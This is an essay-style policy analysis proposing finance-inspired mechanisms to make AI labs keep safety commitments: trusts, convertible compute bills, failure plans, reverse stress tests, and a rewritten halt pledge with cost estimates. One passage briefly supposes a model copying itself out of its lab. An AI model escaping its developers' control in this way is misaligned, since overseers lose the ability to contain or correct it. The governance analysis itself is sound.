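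A lab could similarly pay into an outside trust as its models become more capable. Suppose the trust should hold $8 billion by the time a model crosses a dangerous threshold. If the whole sum were due when the model crossed it, the lab would have a reason to postpone the test that would detect the crossing. Paying $250 million a month for 32 months would reach the same total without one large payment at the threshold. The lab could get some of the money back once an outside evaluator confirmed that its safeguards had reduced the danger.

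The difficulty is measuring the danger a lab poses. Banks can reprice most derivatives every day from market data, and the two sides of a trade check each other's figures because their interests are opposed. The danger from a lab has no market price, tests for it may be months apart, and the lab often runs them itself. Linking payments to spending on training would be easier to verify, because suppliers send invoices, but a model that is cheap to train can be more dangerous than an expensive one.

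Margin could also ruin a weak lab. The $8 billion would be about 4% of Anthropic's probable cash, but a start-up with $5 billion could not pay it. Excusing the start-up would leave the public unprotected, but demanding payment might reduce what it can spend on the staff who guard its models.

Under one Basel requirement that transfers easily to AI labs, firms should agree at the outset how they will calculate initial margin and settle disputes. A lab and its evaluator could likewise agree on their methods and how to settle disputes before either knows which result would suit the lab.

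### Debt that converts at a trigger

Contingent capital is debt that turns into shares, or is written off, when a preset event occurs. In 2008 governments rescued several large banks with public money, so investors who held the banks' riskier debt escaped losses. The Basel Committee (2011) responded by requiring such debt to absorb losses once the authorities decide a bank would otherwise fail or need public capital. If the debt converts into shares, the bank must already have permission to issue them.

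For a lab, the most useful debt to convert into shares might be its computing bills. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for computing in the year from 30 September 2026. If its contracts let it pay suppliers in shares during a halt that an outside evaluator had ordered, a six-month halt would require about $35 billion less cash. Shareholders could approve the new shares in advance to avoid a vote during a crisis. This would remove one reason to refuse a long halt, though unlike a catastrophe bond, it would not raise money for victims.

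Choosing the trigger is harder, as the collapse of Credit Suisse showed. In March 2023 the Swiss regulator, FINMA, wiped out 16.5 billion francs ($21.3 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files*, 2026) of the bank's contingent bonds while arranging its sale to UBS. One trigger was for the bank's capital to fall below 7% of its risk-weighted assets, but this was no help because the accounts still showed adequate capital after customers had lost confidence.

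FINMA relied instead on a clause about public support. A Swiss court overturned the decision in October 2025, holding that the clause covered only support for the bank's capital (Martino, Perotti and Vos, 2026, *The Swiss Job Undone*). The central bank's cash loans to Credit Suisse therefore didn't count, and the government had guaranteed UBS, not Credit Suisse, against losses. The case was still pending in October 2026 (Bilanz, 2026, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*).

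Martino and colleagues consider the ruling too formalistic, and argue that Credit Suisse had drafted the clause narrowly so that investors would accept lower interest. The court acknowledged that the clause did not meet Swiss legal requirements, but upheld it because FINMA had not made the bank change it beforehand. A lab that drafts its own triggers has a similar reason to make them narrow, so an outsider should approve the wording before anyone relies on it. But outsiders can hesitate too, and Martino and colleagues say FINMA acted far too late, partly because it doubted its legal powers.

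A trigger based on share prices would not depend on officials, but traders might manipulate it. Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, argued that such triggers often lead to several equilibrium share prices, or none. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error in their proof and showed that a single equilibrium price can exist when conversion benefits bondholders at shareholders' expense. A simpler objection for a lab is that its shares could be at a record high when its models are most dangerous.

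### Plans for a lab's failure

Large American banks must write resolution plans, or "living wills", that explain how they could go through bankruptcy without severely damaging the financial system. The Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* traces the requirement to the 2008 failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which was more disruptive because the bank hadn't prepared for it. If regulators find a plan inadequate and the bank doesn't fix it, they can limit the bank's growth and eventually make it sell parts of its business.

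A lab's plan would cover different tasks.

| Task | Who takes over | What the lab arranges beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the weights | A secure custodian | An encrypted copy that the custodian already holds |
| Monitoring for misuse | A contractor or another lab | Access to logs, and practice in using them |
| Paying safety staff | A trustee | A year's pay in trust, and contracts that let staff work for the trustee |
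| Vetting buyers | A government agency or an independent panel | Minimum security standards for any buyer |

The custodian needs its copy before the lab files for bankruptcy, because contract terms that take effect only when a company files are generally unenforceable under American bankruptcy law. But an extra copy gives thieves another target, and the lab's creditors might challenge the arrangement. No agency has the power to take over a failed lab the way the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes over a failed bank.

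Even for banks, nobody knows how well these plans would work. In 2016 GAO called their usefulness uncertain, partly because no large company had gone through bankruptcy with one. In June 2026 the FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, proposed replacing the banks' long narratives with rapid access to operational data (Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*). Similarly, a lab would gain more from rehearsing the handover than from describing it at length. The largest banks file a plan every other year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Resolution plans*, but a lab may release several models in that time, so it would have to rehearse often.

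### Starting from the broken promise

An ordinary stress test starts with a shock, such as a recession, and estimates whether a bank would survive it. A reverse stress test assumes that the bank has failed and works backwards to what could have caused the failure. Regulators began to promote reverse stress tests in 2009, after finding that banks' earlier tests had mostly used mild shocks and underestimated how risks could compound. Pugachevsky notes that international rules now also require banks to look for risks that are correlated with a counterparty's creditworthiness, and to consider shocks that change the usual relationships between risks.

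A lab's board could do this every year with its most expensive promise. Mengesha describes situations that the labs' frameworks don't cover, such as a model that copies itself out of the lab but can't improve itself, or a cyberattack that compromises safety at biological laboratories. Directors could ask what the lab's promises would require in each case, and who would notice if the lab did nothing.

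A bank has clearly failed when it can't pay its debts, but a lab can follow the wording of a promise and still defeat its purpose. The test therefore has to start from the harm that the promise should have prevented. It also needs outside participants, because managers may not suggest their own share options as the cause.

### Whether a lab should keep its freedom to decide

All these remedies limit a lab's freedom to respond to unforeseen facts, which is the main objection to binding promises. A lab under a strict duty to halt might have to stop defensive work during a cyberattack or let a careless rival take the lead, even if the people who wrote the rule would not have wanted either.

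Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic reply in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one example, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it won't build dams to protect them. But once the houses are there, building dams becomes the best choice. People expect this, so they build anyway. The government acts sensibly at every stage and still gets the result it wanted to avoid. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

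The government in this example means well, so the argument applies to sincere labs too. A lab may honestly believe today that it should halt if its safeguards fall behind, and later believe that it should continue because a rival is a week away. A close race gives the lab new facts and a strong temptation to misread them. If rivals expect the lab to change its mind, its pledge won't reassure them or persuade them to slow down.

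Whether a strict rule is better than discretion depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a duty to halt applies in 100 cases, and halting is wrong in 10 of them, at a cost of $20 billion each. A strict rule then costs $200 billion. A lab with discretion avoids those mistakes but wrongly continues in 30 of the other 90 cases. If each of those 30 costs the public an expected $50 billion, discretion costs $1.5 trillion. The strict rule would be worse only if each mistaken halt cost more than $150 billion, which it might if halting let a careless company build the decisive system.

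Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change, for instance by delaying new ones by two years. If Anthropic had been required to wait two years before weakening its safety policy, the February 2026 rewrite would not take effect until February 2028. The older policy, with its possible duty to halt, would still have been in force when Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. Kydland and Prescott would have allowed faster changes in an emergency. For a lab, that exception would defeat the purpose of the delay unless an outsider had to approve its use.

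Some plans can be useful without being binding. Mengesha argues that safety frameworks focus on prevention, so when it fails, labs and governments may have to discuss their responses for the first time during the crisis. The proposed registry of emergency plans would help them practise beforehand. Mengesha thinks transparency might improve coordination considerably even without legal commitments, but accepts that organisations could file plans they don't intend to carry out. Labs may also resist precise triggers because vagueness preserves their bargaining power.

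Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends that governments draft agreements now for use in an AI crisis. The drafts would fix the main obligations but let officials adapt separate parts to events, which partly answers the objection about flexibility. Chatham House also suggests emergency powers that start automatically when defined conditions occur, with courts checking their use. It cites the precedent of an American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, which was ready years before countries agreed the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The draft saved time once countries were willing to act, but it could not be used before then.

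### Rewriting one commitment

Suppose a lab promises, "If we find that a model is too dangerous, we will pause its development until adequate safeguards are in place, and pay for the work from our own resources." A reverse stress test would begin with a catastrophe caused by a model that the lab never paused. The table lists ways this could happen without the lab clearly breaking this promise.

| Original wording | What went wrong | Rewritten clause |
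|---|---|---|
| "If we find" | The lab postponed its tests | An outside evaluator tests every three months, and a missed test triggers a halt |
| "too dangerous" | Managers raised the threshold | The lab publishes its thresholds and must give two years' notice before weakening them |
| "pause its development" | Work continued on a copy | The halt covers copies and successors, and suppliers stop providing computing power for them |
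| "until adequate safeguards are in place" | The lab approved its own safeguards | The halt lasts at least three months, and only the evaluator can end it |
| "from our own resources" | The reserve was in the lab's shares | A trust holds $2 billion in short-term government debt, and suppliers accept shares during a halt |

An independent panel could also grant exceptions for unforeseen facts, as long as it published its reasons.

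To estimate the cost of the new wording, suppose the lab has annual revenue of $60 billion. Each year there is a 6% chance that it needs to halt while its rivals are far behind, at a cost of $1 billion a month, and a 4% chance that it needs to halt in a close race, at a cost of $10 billion a month. Either halt would need to last four months. Under the original wording, the lab would halt in the first case and find a reason to continue in the second.

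| Added cost | Calculation | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Fixed fee | $50m |
| Safe reserve | $2bn earns 4% instead of 12% | $160m |
| Suppliers' fee for accepting shares | 1% of $12bn in bills | $120m |
| Halts in close races | 4% × 4 months × $10bn | $1,600m |
| False alarms | 2% × 3 months × $4.6bn | $276m |
| Total | | $2,206m |

The false-alarm figure assumes the same mix of close races and comfortable leads. The total cost is about 3.7% of revenue, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from halts that the lab had already promised. The original pledge looked cheap only because the lab would not have kept it in a close race. The tests, the reserve and the suppliers' fee together cost $330 million, or about 0.6% of revenue.

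Paying for these things would not guarantee a halt. Losing a $2 billion trust would not deter a lab from continuing if stopping for four months would lose it $40 billion. The clause that lets suppliers cut off computing power is therefore the most important one, but it depends on companies that would lose business by using it and may own shares in the lab. A lab with its own data centres could ignore the clause, and a government could order any lab to continue.

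The rewrite would cost less if the lab's rivals also had to halt. If that reduced the cost of a halt in a close race from $10 billion to $2 billion a month, the rewrite would cost about $734 million a year, or 1.2% of revenue. A federal law such as the one Amodei has proposed could have that effect among American labs.
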